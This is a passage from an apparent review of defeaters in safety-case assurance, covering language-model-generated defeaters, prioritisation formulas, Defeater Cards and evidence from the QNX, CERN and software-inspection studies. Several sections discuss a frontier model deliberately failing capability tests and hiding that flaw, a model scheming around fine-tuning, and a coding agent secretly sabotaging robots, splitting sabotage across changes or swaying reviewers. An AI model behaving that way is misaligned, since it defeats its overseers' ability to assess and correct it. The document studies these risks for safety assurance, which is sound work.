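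*CoDefeater* (2024), by the group that later produced the taxonomy, took a similar approach with an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. On 58 statements from the collider's safety case, the model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters and suggested five new ones. It was weak on doubts about the argument's implicit assumptions, which are often the doubts a reviewer most needs help with.

Graydon and Lehman object that the models may have seen these safety cases in training, since the papers containing them were already public. Khakzad Shahandashti concedes the possibility but reworded some of the material to reduce the risk. A more basic problem is that such studies treat the human-written list of defeaters as the right answer. Khakzad Shahandashti counted it as a shortcoming when the model produced fewer defeaters than people had, and Graydon and Lehman asked what the right number would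 be. If people overlooked a defeater, a model that found it would get no credit.

### Asking the developers

Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) obtained better evidence in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* by consulting the safety cases' developers, who can tell whether a doubt applies to their system when an outside assessor often cannot. The researchers generated 171 defeaters for two industrial systems, the collider's protection system and a car's adaptive cruise control. The developers confirmed 25% of them, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument.

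But that figure counts plausible doubts as well as correct ones, so the number of actual errors could be much lower. Some of the researchers had also helped to write the collider's safety case. This could bias the result in either direction, because people may be slow to see errors in their own arguments or keen for their own study to succeed.

In a later talk with the same title, Viger (2025) added that about 52% of the defeaters gave concrete information about what was wrong, where and why. Only about 5% could not be fixed, for example because they were incoherent or irrelevant. Viger also described a study in which eight practitioners used the tool while developing safety cases. They added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases and found the tool especially useful as a check after their own first pass. People alone found about 23% of the defeaters, and the model alone found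 about 30%.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can contribute new doubts. It does not show how many of those doubts were correct, because adding a defeater to a case only means somebody thinks it deserves an answer.

Viger argues that the model's errors are fairly harmless here because they create false doubt, which leads to too much caution, rather than false confidence. This is partly right, and it is an advantage over asking a model to write the safety argument, but false doubts take time to dismiss. At ten minutes each, the roughly 128 unconfirmed defeaters would take about 21 hours, and they covered only nine fragments of two cases with more than 800 nodes between them. A tired reviewer may start dismissing good doubts along with bad ones. Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising a model's output differs from doing the analysis oneself, and that nobody knows how well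 people supervise. A long list of answered doubts can also produce false confidence if it persuades the developer that the search is complete.

### Scoring defeaters automatically

One response to the extra work is to have software sort the good defeaters from the bad. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, tried this with the defeaters from Viger and colleagues' study. Two reviewers had given each defeater separate marks from 0 to 2 for how well it stated what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. One defeater, for example, was that the effectiveness of a car's "black box" radar system was uncertain. It got 1 for the flaw, which was vague, 0 for the location, because it identified no particular claim, and 2 for the reason, because failures in an unanalysed system are hard to predict.

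The reviewers often disagreed. For the cruise control system, they gave the same mark for "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. They gave the top mark so often that chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was therefore (0.56 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57), or about −0.02. Agreement was better on "where", with a kappa of 0.44 for the cruise control system and 0.33 for the collider. However, the "where" mark shows only whether a reviewer thought the defeater gave a specific location, not whether that location was correct.

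Rohlinger and colleagues trained classifiers on the defeaters the reviewers agreed on and tested them mainly on those they disagreed on. They report an average F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, of 0.84. This score appears to count a mark as right if it matches either reviewer. That is generous, because the reviewers nearly always chose 1 or 2, so when they disagreed, either mark would usually count as right. Against one reviewer at a time, the classifier the researchers considered best overall scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It also gave higher marks than the reviewers did. In the cruise control test set, it gave the top mark for "what" to 36 of 42 defeaters, while one reviewer gave it to 23 and the other to 27.

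Software like this could filter out vague defeaters before anyone spends time on them. It cannot pick out the correct ones, because it learned from scores for how clearly a defeater makes its point, so a clear and specific but mistaken objection would score well.

### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues had language models do the whole review. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reviewed four assurance cases, using the four stages of Tim Kelly's review procedure. With three prompt styles and five runs of each, this produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers then rated them from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful they were.

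At the stage where reviewers look for defeaters, detailed instructions made the models' reviews much more informative. Average informativeness scores, where lower is better, ranged from 2.85 to 3.65 with a basic prompt and from 1.1 to 1.3 with step-by-step instructions and an example of a human review. But these scores only measure how well the reviews are explained. Yu and colleagues had no set of known flaws to compare the reviews with, so they could not measure how many flaws the models found or missed.

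Their main example of an informative review is DeepSeek-R1's observation that an infusion pump claim, "overinfusion" is mitigated, had no support. That is correct, but a program that looks for unsupported claims would also have caught it. In another of the cases, some claims had no support because there was no space left in the paper that published the case, so flagging them would reveal nothing about the system. The models also cited elements that did not exist, and sometimes failed to list all the duplicate labels when told to.

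The models gave every case middling marks on average but rarely agreed on individual cases. Across the 12 combinations of review stage and prompt, a measure of agreement similar to Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. A developer who relied on one model's mark for its safety case might get a different verdict from another.

There do not yet seem to be any published results for models released in 2026. The study by Rohlinger and colleagues appeared online in July 2026, but it scores defeaters that GPT-4 wrote in 2024. Current models are far more capable, so these scores probably understate what they could find. As models get better at writing persuasive objections, however, plausibility ratings will become less useful for telling correct doubts from incorrect ones.

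### When author and reviewer share blind spots

A developer may use a language model to draft its safety case, a reviewer may use the same model to check the draft, and a tool may use it again to generate defeaters. Suppose each step misses 20% of the flaws. If the steps miss flaws independently, 0.8% of flaws will escape all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all miss the same flaws, 20% will escape, as many as after the first step alone.

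Using two separate lists to estimate how many flaws were missed is also unreliable when similar models produce the lists. If two copies of one model each find ten flaws in the Model M case and nine are the same, the calculation gives a total of about 11 (10 × 10 ÷ 9). The copies have found 11 between them, so the search looks complete, but the lists may overlap only because both copies tend to find the same kinds of flaws.

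Graydon and Lehman expect language models to reproduce patterns from their training data, including its mistakes, and to struggle with unusual cases. If so, a language model would reliably raise the doubts that people already write about for frontier models, such as deliberate failure and missing tools, but would be less reliable at raising a problem peculiar to M. People share blind spots too, especially if they trained in the same field or work for the same company. In Viger's study, people and the model each found defeaters that the other missed, which suggests that using both is better than relying on either alone.

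It is less clear whether using several different models would help. The low agreement that Yu and colleagues found does not show that models reason independently, because they measured agreement on marks, and models can give a case different marks while missing the same flaw. Graydon and Lehman suggest giving people checklists of defeaters instead, which would take fewer resources. Any claim that a model improves the search should therefore be tested by comparing the model with a person using a good checklist.

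With frontier AI, the model that generates the defeaters may be M itself or a closely related model. If M would fail a capability test on purpose, it might also leave out the defeater that would expose this. A developer should at least use a different model to generate defeaters, and should not treat M's failure to find problems as evidence that there are none.

Reviewers could measure shared blind spots directly by planting flaws in an unpublished safety case and recording which ones each person and model finds. If a second model misses most of the flaws that the first missed, it adds little. The test cannot reveal a blind spot that everyone involved shares, because somebody has to think of a flaw to plant it.

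## Recording, ranking and accepting defeaters

A thorough search can turn up dozens of defeaters, and a developer may have only a few people to investigate them. The developer has to record each defeater, decide which to investigate first and track what happens to them. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to document this work within the safety case, much as engineers keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and what they have done about it.

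### From first doubt to final status

A reviewer might suspect that M would pass the proxy tests if it had the software tools that engineers will give it. Once the reviewer adds this doubt to the case as a defeater, the inability claim and the top claim become unsupported. The developer investigates by repeating the ten tests with the tools. If M still fails all ten, the developer has refuted the defeater and can add the new results to the case.

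If M passes, the reviewer was right. Barrett and colleagues say the developer must then change the argument, the system or both. The developer could narrow the top claim to cover only engineers who use M without tools, or it could remove the tools. Either change may introduce new defeaters. For example, engineers might reconnect the tools because M is much less useful without them.

The investigation may also be inconclusive, perhaps because the tools kept crashing. The claims then stay unsupported until the developer finds a better test or the people responsible accept the doubt, which Assurance 2.0 allows only if the risk is small enough. Barrett and colleagues found that this risk can be impossible to estimate. In their cyberattack example, the developer relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee what new kinds of attack AI might make possible. Accepting any remaining doubt about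 the monitoring would mean estimating the harm from those unforeseen attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that the world could withstand an attack that the monitoring missed, though that argument would also need evidence.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends turning each defeater into an ordinary claim once there is evidence to answer it. The developer should still keep the original doubt in its log, because the old test results will not answer it for a new version of M.

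### Which doubt to investigate first

Because a single open defeater leaves the top claim unsupported, the developer has to deal with all of them eventually. The order still matters. A doubt that forces a redesign can make weeks of work on other doubts worthless, and if people are already using the model, finding a fatal flaw sooner means less time exposed to it. Barrett and colleagues propose this order:

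1. Investigate defeaters that challenge a reasoning step.
2. Investigate defeaters that, if right, would require the widest changes to the argument or the system.
3. Give each remaining defeater a score, and start with the highest.

The score is (probability × its weight + impact × its weight) ÷ (effort × its weight). Probability is the chance that the defeater is right. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the developer refuted the defeater. Effort is a judgement, from 0 to 1, of how much work the investigation would take. Each team chooses its own weights, so a team with few staff might give more weight to effort.

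They apply the method to their claim that a developer could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. One defeater is that new attacks have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks. The second is that executives under pressure to keep the model online might ignore the shutdown protocol. The second defeater challenges a side claim that a successful test of the protocol is representative of a real emergency.

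They find the impacts by multiplying made-up confidence values for each part of the argument, which gives a confidence of 0.17 in the seven-day claim. Refuting the first defeater would raise this to 0.25, and refuting the second would raise it to 0.20. They judge that neither defeater challenges a reasoning step or would require much wider changes than the other, so they move directly to scoring, with every weight set to 1.

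| Factor | Attacks go unnoticed | Executives ignore the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 = 1.38 | (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85 |

The developer should therefore investigate the unnoticed attacks first. This order seems right, but impact barely affects the result. Without impact, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. Barrett and colleagues notice that the impacts are much smaller than the probabilities and advise teams to check how the choice of weights affects the order.

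The underlying problem is that the formula adds probability to impact, and different weights would not fix that. Suppose a third defeater is 90% likely to be right and takes as much effort as the first, but has an impact of only 0.001. It scores 1.50 and ranks first, although it hardly matters. Multiplying probability by impact would put it last. Even then, the impact would be the confidence gained if the doubt is wrong, whereas a developer mostly wants to know how much damage the doubt would do if it is right.

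The first step of the method also depends on how the author wrote the argument. If the author had left out the side claim about the protocol test, the doubt about executives would have challenged the reasoning step and come first. The method also assumes that defeaters are independent, but one evaluation may settle two doubts, or a redesign prompted by one doubt may make another irrelevant. Barrett and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

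The first two steps are more useful than the score, and they don't need numbers. In the Model M case, they would rank deliberate failure above a corrupt log from one test, because the developer would need a different argument if M had failed on purpose.

### Language models as stand-in experts

Someone has to supply the probabilities for the score. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that few experts understand both AI development and the relevant kind of harm, and that consulting them is expensive. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models instead, and they tested a panel of GPT-4o-mini copies on forecasting questions. The panel followed the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. It stopped after five rounds, or earlier if its estimates were close enough together.

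They ran the panel ten times on eight defeaters from a published template for a cyberattack safety case. The panel rated seven between 62% and 73% likely to be right. It gave 19% to the eighth, which was that a model might scheme and so get around fine-tuning. The estimate for each defeater had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points across the ten runs, which they count in the method's favour.

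But a panel that made the same mistake every time would be just as consistent. The estimates also help little with ranking, because the seven similar ones differ by not much more than the variation between runs. The forecasting questions could be checked against known answers, but there is no comparable record of whether executives shut down profitable models in an emergency. Barrett and colleagues used language models partly because they lacked the time and contacts to consult people, and they expect human experts to remain involved for now.

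Newer models have done well on a more relevant task. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, asked panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 to predict how AI agents would score on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the scores of other agents. The average error was about five percentage points, but the ranges the panelists gave as plausible contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The panels also differed most from human experts on questions where everyone was least certain, such as long-range predictions, and many defeaters concern questions of that kind.

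In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of human estimates on average, but their estimates varied less than the humans' did. The simulated experts may have really agreed, or giving the model different roles may have barely changed its answers.

Such estimates are probably good enough for deciding what to investigate first, since a mistake usually only delays the right investigation. Dismissing or accepting a defeater requires stronger evidence than this, because a mistake there could leave a real flaw in the case.

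### Defeater Cards

A later reader also can't learn from a score what the doubt was or how anyone answered it. *Defeater Cards*, published in June 2026 by researchers at Iowa State University, proposes recording both on a standard form with a header and six questions.

| Part of the card | What it records | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Identifier, tag, type, version, date and status | To track the defeater as the system changes |
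| What? | The node affected, the doubt, and how it came to light | To separate observed problems from hypothetical ones |
| Why? | Reasons for raising or dismissing it, assumptions and severity | To let others check the reasoning |
| Who? | The expertise of the people involved, and any software used | To reveal likely blind spots |
| When? | What triggers the problem, how often, and at what stage | To show when to look at it again |
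| Where? | The component and operating conditions affected | To stop people applying the doubt too widely or too narrowly |
| How? | The remedy, its reliability and limits, and the remaining risk | To show whether the remedy is good enough |

The form ends with a space for comments, including disagreements. To design the form, the researchers gathered 46 papers on safety cases and on documentation in related fields. Two of the researchers independently sorted the material into themes, which the team turned into 16 criteria. One criterion is to keep the arguments for and against a doubt, because a rejected argument can be as informative as an accepted one.

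The researchers tested the form by filling it in themselves. They describe two cards in detail, one for a drone and one for a circuit made of DNA, and have published twelve more covering seven systems. These examples show that the form suits very different technologies. The researchers have not tested whether reviewers with cards find more flaws or judge them better, and they leave user studies to future work.

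The claim on the drone card is that the drone reliably identifies nearby hazards in the air. The defeater is that its sensors sometimes disagree, for example when radar picks up clutter, so the drone switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The proposed remedy is to stop the camera pointing too close to the sun, which should help with glare, one trigger listed on the card, but not with radar clutter. Completing every field did not prevent this mismatch, but a reader can spot it because the cause and the remedy are on the same card.

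Cards also take time to fill in. Each has more than 20 fields, so the 127 defeaters that Jarzębowicz and Wardziński recorded for their infusion pump would have needed over 2,500 entries. The researchers admit a trade-off between completeness and practicality, and suggest starting with systems that one team builds and another maintains. A developer could also save full cards for serious doubts and record each of the others in a single line.

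### What the RobotCorp labels tell a reviewer

Even a one-line entry usually has a status and a severity. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, use both in a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write software for its robots, and the case considers whether the agent might secretly sabotage them. It combines an inability argument borrowed from Google DeepMind with checks on the agent's code and physical limits on the robots. The team listed 18 defeaters, including these:

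| Defeater | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may act faster than its overseers can respond | Acknowledged, unresolved | High |
| Employees may change their behaviour unpredictably as they keep using the agent | Open | High, but more evidence cannot solve it |
| One of the checks has no precedent, so nobody knows how well it should perform | Acknowledged, unresolved | Moderate |
| The agent may have non-human abilities that get past oversight | Not resolved, less important given the new checks | Moderate |
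| Nobody has shown that oversight designed for people works on AI | Superseded | Low |

The labels help a reviewer with little time. The team rated six defeaters as high severity, but three of them concern the inability argument, which the team plans to delete, so the reviewer can start with the other three. The note about employees can also help the company avoid spending money on studies that would not settle the matter.

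The status labels are less clear. All but one of the 18 defeaters are unresolved, but the team uses six different labels for them, including "open, acknowledged" and "addressed, unresolved", without explaining the differences. A reviewer who reads "acknowledged, unresolved" learns that the problem is known but unsolved, but not who is responsible for solving it, what they have tried, what result would settle it, or whether the company may go ahead in the meantime.

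An appendix supplies some of this for the doubt about the agent's speed. The agent cannot add code to a product until the code has passed every check, so working quickly gains it little. If somebody discovers sabotage later, RobotCorp will suspend the agent and withdraw everything it has written since the last version known to be clean. The team has not yet gathered evidence that these measures work. A board would want to know that the plan is detailed but untested, which the label does not show.

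The fourth row has a more serious problem. The team treats the agent's non-human abilities as less important because of the new checks on its code, but those checks are also untested. In its own guidance, the team warns against doubts that are "acknowledged only locally but neutralised globally", yet it reports finding none. RobotCorp is not yet asking to deploy the agent, however. The defeaters were so serious that the team asked instead whether the company should keep funding development of the safeguards. The list may be good enough for that decision, but it would not be for deployment, especially as the team has not yet analysed the remaining risk.

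### How a list can mislead

The RobotCorp team had no product to sell, but a company that does could fill its list with easy doubts, answer them all honestly and leave out the most important one. *Defeater Cards* calls such tactics "defeater hacking", and its severity field should help readers to discount padding. But the same company usually assigns the severity, and readers cannot learn from the ratings which doubts were left out. *Defeater Cards* also suggests formal criteria for completeness, software that extracts doubts from logs and past failures, and assessment by outsiders. A new model has few past failures to draw on, so outside assessment probably matters most for frontier AI.

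Outside reviewers may still miss an omission if they start from the developer's list, because they will tend to check the answers on it. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers each began by reading a Google DeepMind safety case alone and noting concerns. They recommend that reviewers also work out independently how a model could cause serious harm, then compare their findings with the developer's analysis.

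This protected the reviewers from one another's opinions but not from the developer's, since DeepMind's case already included some of its own defeaters. Under a stricter procedure, the developer would hold back its list until the reviewers had handed in theirs. The reviewers would waste some time on doubts the developer had already answered, but any serious doubt that appeared only on their list would be evidence that the developer had not searched well enough.

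A list can also mislead when the developer dismisses a doubt without giving a reason. Writing down the reason fixes this. The RobotCorp team, for example, recorded what happened to ten doubts about oversight and why, and marked four as "cancelled". One of the four was that the agent could split sabotage across several changes so that no single change looked suspicious. The team cancelled it because the new checks do not depend on human reviewers outwitting the agent.

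That reason does not resolve the doubt, because the new checks still have to catch sabotage split across several changes, and the check designed for that is the one without a precedent in the table above. Another cancelled doubt, that the agent's descriptions of its own work could sway reviewers, reappears as a defeater elsewhere in the case. So "cancelled" partly means that the team has moved the doubt to a different node, which a reader would have had little chance of noticing without the written reasons.

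Finally, a developer may disclose a serious doubt and then carry on as if disclosure had resolved it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose a safeguard for gaps in a decision-maker's understanding that would also suit this problem. For each gap, the decision-maker records how well they understand the matter and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must resolve the gap, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or decline to decide.

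A board could do the same for every open defeater. To let engineers use M, it would have to state in writing either that its decision did not depend on whether M had failed on purpose or that it was relying on a named person's judgement. The first statement would be hard to defend. The RobotCorp team drafted such statements but did not test whether they improved decisions.

Whoever accepts a defeater should also record what would reopen the question. RobotCorp's case includes a rule that could serve as a model. After any change to the agent's version, permissions or surrounding software, the agent may propose code but cannot add any to a product until it passes the checks again.

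## What trials in safety engineering show about defeaters

No published controlled experiment seems to have tested whether reviewers find more flaws with defeaters than with an ordinary claim tree. The best direct evidence comes from one company's experience and a case study of a particle accelerator. Some experiments on a related problem, finding mistakes in software documents, are also useful.

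### BlackBerry QNX's seventh safety case

Between 2010 and 2016, BlackBerry QNX prepared six assurance cases for its operating system, and all six satisfied the external auditors. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that the company wrote each argument twice, in GSN because auditors expected it and as a Bayesian belief network to convince its own safety engineers. For the 2018 certification, the company kept GSN but added eliminative induction. It asked engineers for every doubt they had about the system's safety, then tried to eliminate each one.

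This revealed more than twenty procedural and technical problems that the earlier cases had missed. The company fixed the trivial ones immediately. Others would take longer to fix, and for these it sent thirteen concession requests to its certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In a concession request, a company admits that it does not yet fully comply with part of a standard and explains how it will comply.

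One problem concerned static analysis, in which software checks code for likely errors without running it. Programmers who submit a code change for review must publish the results of this check and justify any new warnings. While preparing the earlier cases, the company had always asked whether programmers followed this rule. They said they did, and an audit of randomly chosen review requests supported them. In 2018, the company instead asked whether anyone could think of a time when somebody had not followed it, and some programmers could. They always published the results for the first version of a change, but not always for versions revised after review. This had worried them for some time but had seemed too minor to report.

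Another doubt was about fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause errors in the core of the operating system to see how it responds. They could not show that these errors were like the random ones that occur in real use, so they began making the tests more realistic. The proxy tests for Model M raise a similar doubt.

The problems at QNX were evidently real, since a company has little reason to admit thirteen compliance failures to its certifier unless it believes they happened. That is better evidence of correctness than the language model studies provided, because people in those studies mostly judged whether a doubt was reasonable. The importance of the problems is less clear. Hobbs allows that the lapse in static analysis might not matter much in itself, and says that ordinary audits could have found every problem the paper describes in detail, although they had not.

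It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new method. The company had already done this six times, and people trying out a new method may look harder than usual. Hobbs does not report how many problems each earlier case uncovered. If each had also found twenty that its predecessors missed, the 2018 result would be unremarkable. Still, some of the problems had existed for a while, and experienced staff and auditors had had several chances to find them, so it seems likely that asking for doubts helped.

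The method may even have saved QNX time, because the company no longer had to prepare a second version of the argument. Most developers would not save time this way, since they do not write their safety cases twice.

### A safety case for the Large Hadron Collider

A beam in CERN's Large Hadron Collider has as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots. If a beam becomes unstable, a protection system diverts it into a large block of graphite before it can damage the machine. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) describes an eliminative argument that this system works, which three engineers from the consultancy Critical Systems Labs and a doctoral student wrote using public documents. Researchers later had a language model generate defeaters for the same argument.

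The argument has 506 nodes, including 105 defeaters, and took 91.9 workdays to write and review. Viger and colleagues call this negligible beside the ten years it took to build the collider and the roughly $200 million its protection system cost. Someone choosing a review method would find it more useful to know what the same people could have found in 92 days by other means. The 91.9 days also include the time they spent learning how the system works and writing the positive argument, so the figure does not show how much time the defeaters took.

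Three senior CERN experts then examined the argument and the list of defeaters, and confirmed that ten defeaters were relevant doubts the public documents had not dealt with in detail. The documents were therefore incomplete, but CERN may have dealt with the same risks elsewhere. Viger and colleagues report no resulting change to the collider. When the team used the argument to propose performance indicators for the protection system, CERN replied that it already tracked them.

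#### Precision and recall

Viger and colleagues summarise the results as precision and recall. Precision is the share of the defeaters the team considered relevant that CERN also considered relevant. CERN agreed on all 102, so precision was 1. Recall is the share of all relevant defeaters that the team had identified. CERN identified six that the team had missed, so recall was 102 ÷ (102 + 6), or 0.94.

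The precision figure counts relevant doubts as successes even when they are mistaken, so it is less impressive than it sounds. For example, one defeater was that a preset energy value in the monitoring system might be wrong. It counts as a success even though the team found thorough evidence that such values were right. A stricter measure would include only the 15 defeaters the team thought the documents had left unanswered or unexplored. CERN confirmed ten of these and explained how it had dealt with the other five, so the team was right in two thirds of these cases.

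Recall has a more serious problem, because nobody knows how many relevant doubts there are. The figure of 0.94 depends on what three experts happened to add. Of the six defeaters the team "missed", it had listed two but dismissed them as irrelevant, and it had written three as ordinary claims, so only one was completely new. If there were another 50 relevant doubts that neither the team nor CERN thought of, true recall would be about 0.65 (102 ÷ 158), but the published figure would still be 0.94.

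The experts also worked from the team's own argument and list, so nobody can use the overlap between the two groups to estimate how many doubts remain.

#### No comparison group

The study had no second team that used the same documents and the same 92 days to write an ordinary claim tree or simply list everything that might go wrong. Viger and colleagues say that comparing methods was outside the scope of their study, though they hope others will use it as a benchmark. The ten doubts could therefore have come from using defeaters, from writing any structured argument, or from having four capable people study the system for three months. Critical Systems Labs had also audited parts of the protection system between 2009 and 2012, so its engineers may have known where to look.

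Each of the four authors wrote the branch for one subsystem, and together they later added six cross-references between branches, all beneath defeaters. For example, the claim that certain components would safely absorb a stray beam held only if the beam had a normal density, which a different subsystem was responsible for monitoring. A tree divided by subsystem could easily have hidden this dependence.

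But the team looked for these connections mainly by taking each defeater and asking whether another subsystem dealt with it, so it is unsurprising that the connections they found were beneath defeaters. The example shows how a defeater can expose a dependency, but someone comparing the claims directly might have found the same one.

### What practitioners report

Diemert, Shortt and Weber's interviews with 19 practitioners provide some evidence from a wider range of projects. Twelve of the practitioners had used defeaters, while all 19 had used peer review and nine had used checklists. Those who had used defeaters generally found them valuable, but were unsure when to stop, what to do with resolved ones and which claims to write as defeaters.

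One anonymous participant called defeaters "the big eye opener". This person's organisation had produced several ordinary safety cases before it first used defeaters, and it then found about 25 new problems, of which about 12 were hard to fix. These numbers are so close to those QNX published that both accounts may describe the same project, so it would be a mistake to count them as two successes.

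The other evidence overlaps too, because Diemert worked on both the interviews and the CERN study. Diemert and colleagues also recruited participants through their own professional networks. People who know researchers in this field are probably more likely than other safety engineers to have tried defeaters and to like them.

The interviews also covered obstacles to checking safety cases by any method. Thirteen people mentioned extra work, the most common obstacle, and 12 mentioned a lack of guidance. Seven mentioned safety culture, including some organisations' reluctance to look for problems they would then have to fix. Seventeen said that such checks had helped their projects, but they were talking about every method they used, including ordinary review. None of this shows how many flaws defeaters found that other methods missed. Diemert and colleagues recommend controlled experiments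 and reports of how much effort each method takes.

### Experiments on guided reading

At QNX and in the CERN study, the people raising doubts were helping to write the safety case. Outside reviewers lack the first-hand memories of QNX's programmers, who could remember times they had not followed a rule. Someone reviewing the Model M case from outside, for example, would not remember the day the testing software crashed. Experiments on software inspection are closer to outside review, because participants look for mistakes in documents that other people wrote.

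Some participants in these experiments read without guidance, and some use a checklist. Others follow a "scenario", a procedure for finding a particular kind of mistake or for reading the document from a particular point of view, such as a tester's. A scenario resembles a search for defeaters because both give the reader a specific way to look for problems.

In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta (1998) tested scenarios on 48 graduate students and 18 professional developers. Teams of three inspected specifications for a car's cruise control and for a system that monitors water levels. Among the professionals, teams using scenarios found 38% of the known faults, compared with 21% for the other teams. Among the students, the figures were 51% and 35%. Checklists were no better than reading without guidance.

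Other researchers had trouble repeating this result. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, used the original investigators' materials in Bari and found no evidence that scenarios helped. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, summarised nine experiments:

| Experiment | Participants | Compared with | Did scenarios find more? |
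|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1995 | 48, university | No guidance and checklist | Yes |
| NASA, 1996 | 25, industry | No guidance | For individuals, only on unfamiliar types of document |
| Kaiserslautern, 1997 | 51, university | No guidance | Yes |
| Bari, 1997 | 30, university | No guidance and checklist | No |
| Trondheim, 1997 | 48, university | Scenarios with less instruction | No |
| Strathclyde, 1998 | 50, university | Checklist | On one document of two |
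| Linköping, 1998 | 24, university | Checklist | No |
| Maryland, 1998 | 66, university | No guidance | Yes |
| Lucent, 1998 | 18, industry | No guidance and checklist | Yes |

A later trial was more favourable. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, studied 60 professional developers inspecting code at Bosch Telecom. Pairs who read from assigned points of view found more defects than pairs with checklists, and spent less time per defect.

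Guided reading therefore seems to help in some circumstances, and the failures suggest which ones they might be. Laitenberger and colleagues note that in two of the unsuccessful student experiments, participants did not know the subject well and had to learn too many new things at once. In Trondheim, readers with fuller instructions took longer and reported fewer possible defects. In the second Maryland experiment, scenarios made no significant difference for the most experienced readers.

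Someone reviewing an eliminative argument for the first time has to learn about inference rules, terminators and three kinds of defeater as well as the system itself. The notation could easily make their review worse. Experienced reviewers should find the notation easier to learn, but they may already know how to look for flaws and so have less to gain from it.

Regnell and colleagues also tested whether reading from different points of view reveals different mistakes. They had 30 students read as a user, a designer or a tester, and the defects each group found did not differ significantly. A manager who asks one reviewer for rebutting defeaters and another for undercutting ones can't assume they will find different flaws either.

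### The question and the notation

When QNX began using defeaters, it changed both the question it asked its engineers and the way it drew the argument. In the static analysis example, the programmers revealed the problem mainly because somebody asked them for an exception to the rule, which a manager could have done without drawing a diagram. Hobbs also gives much of the credit to the question. The diagram may have helped by making somebody ask about each piece of evidence in turn.

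An experiment on security flaws separates the two effects better. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, most of them experienced developers, review a code change containing two known vulnerabilities. One group received no special instructions. A second group had to look for security problems, a third had the same instruction and a security checklist, and a fourth had a shorter checklist written for this code and its vulnerabilities.

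Reviewers who had to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities. Neither checklist produced a significant further improvement, although the shorter one covered the flaws in the code. If safety cases are similar, reviewers will find most of the extra flaws by being told to look for ways M's test results could mislead, and using the notation will help them find few more.

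That may underestimate the value of structure in a large safety case. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of research, reports that checklists can help with complex reviews but may make simpler ones worse. It also reports that reviewers comment more on the files they see first. A procedure that made reviewers visit every node in a 500-node argument might counteract this tendency.

Checklists also differ from defeaters because they only suggest where to look. Braz and colleagues studied whether people detected vulnerabilities, so their result does not show whether a diagram helps people locate a flaw or work out its consequences.

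Some indirect evidence suggests that keeping a record matters. Porter and Votta compared the faults that each reviewer had written down with the faults their team reported after a meeting. On average, teams of professionals found 5.0% of the known faults for the first time in their meetings but lost 6.7% that somebody had already found. Reviewers may have talked each other out of the lost faults, or forgotten why they had noticed them. Requiring people to record a reason whenever they drop a doubt should prevent some of these losses, though the same rule could be applied to an ordinary list of comments.

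### A fair test

An experiment could measure the effects of the question and the notation separately by giving three groups of reviewers the same safety cases:

- The tree group reviews an ordinary claim tree using Kelly's stages and writes comments.
- The question group does the same, but must also ask how each claim, step and item of evidence could be wrong, and list the answers.
- The defeater group asks the same question, but records each answer as a defeater on a node and uses software to trace its effects.

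If the question group finds more flaws than the tree group, the question helps. If the defeater group finds even more, the notation helps too. The question may make less difference here than it did at QNX, because Kelly's stages already include a search for counter-evidence.

The experimenters would plant flaws in unpublished safety cases so that they knew what there was to find. In the Model M case, they might replace the test report with one for an earlier version, make the tests so hard that no model could pass, or delete the claim that T is the only serious harm. They should include omissions and changes of meaning as well as flaws confined to one node, because a test with only single-node flaws would favour defeaters. Ideally, the people planting the flaws would not know which methods were being tested. Some sound parts of the argument should look suspicious, so that the experimenters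 can also count false alarms.

Every group should have the same number of hours, including time for recording doubts. If the defeater group spends three of its ten hours entering defeaters into software, those hours should count, because the method requires that work. Training should also be equally long for every group, since otherwise an improvement might come from extra practice. The other groups can practise reviewing while the defeater group learns the notation. The defeater group needs enough training to use the notation comfortably, or the experiment may repeat the problems of the student trials.

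Each reviewer should use only one method. Porter and Votta never asked a team that had used scenarios to go back to a checklist or to unguided reading, because they thought the experience might affect how the team worked. Reviewers who have learned to look for defeaters would probably keep looking for them in an ordinary tree.

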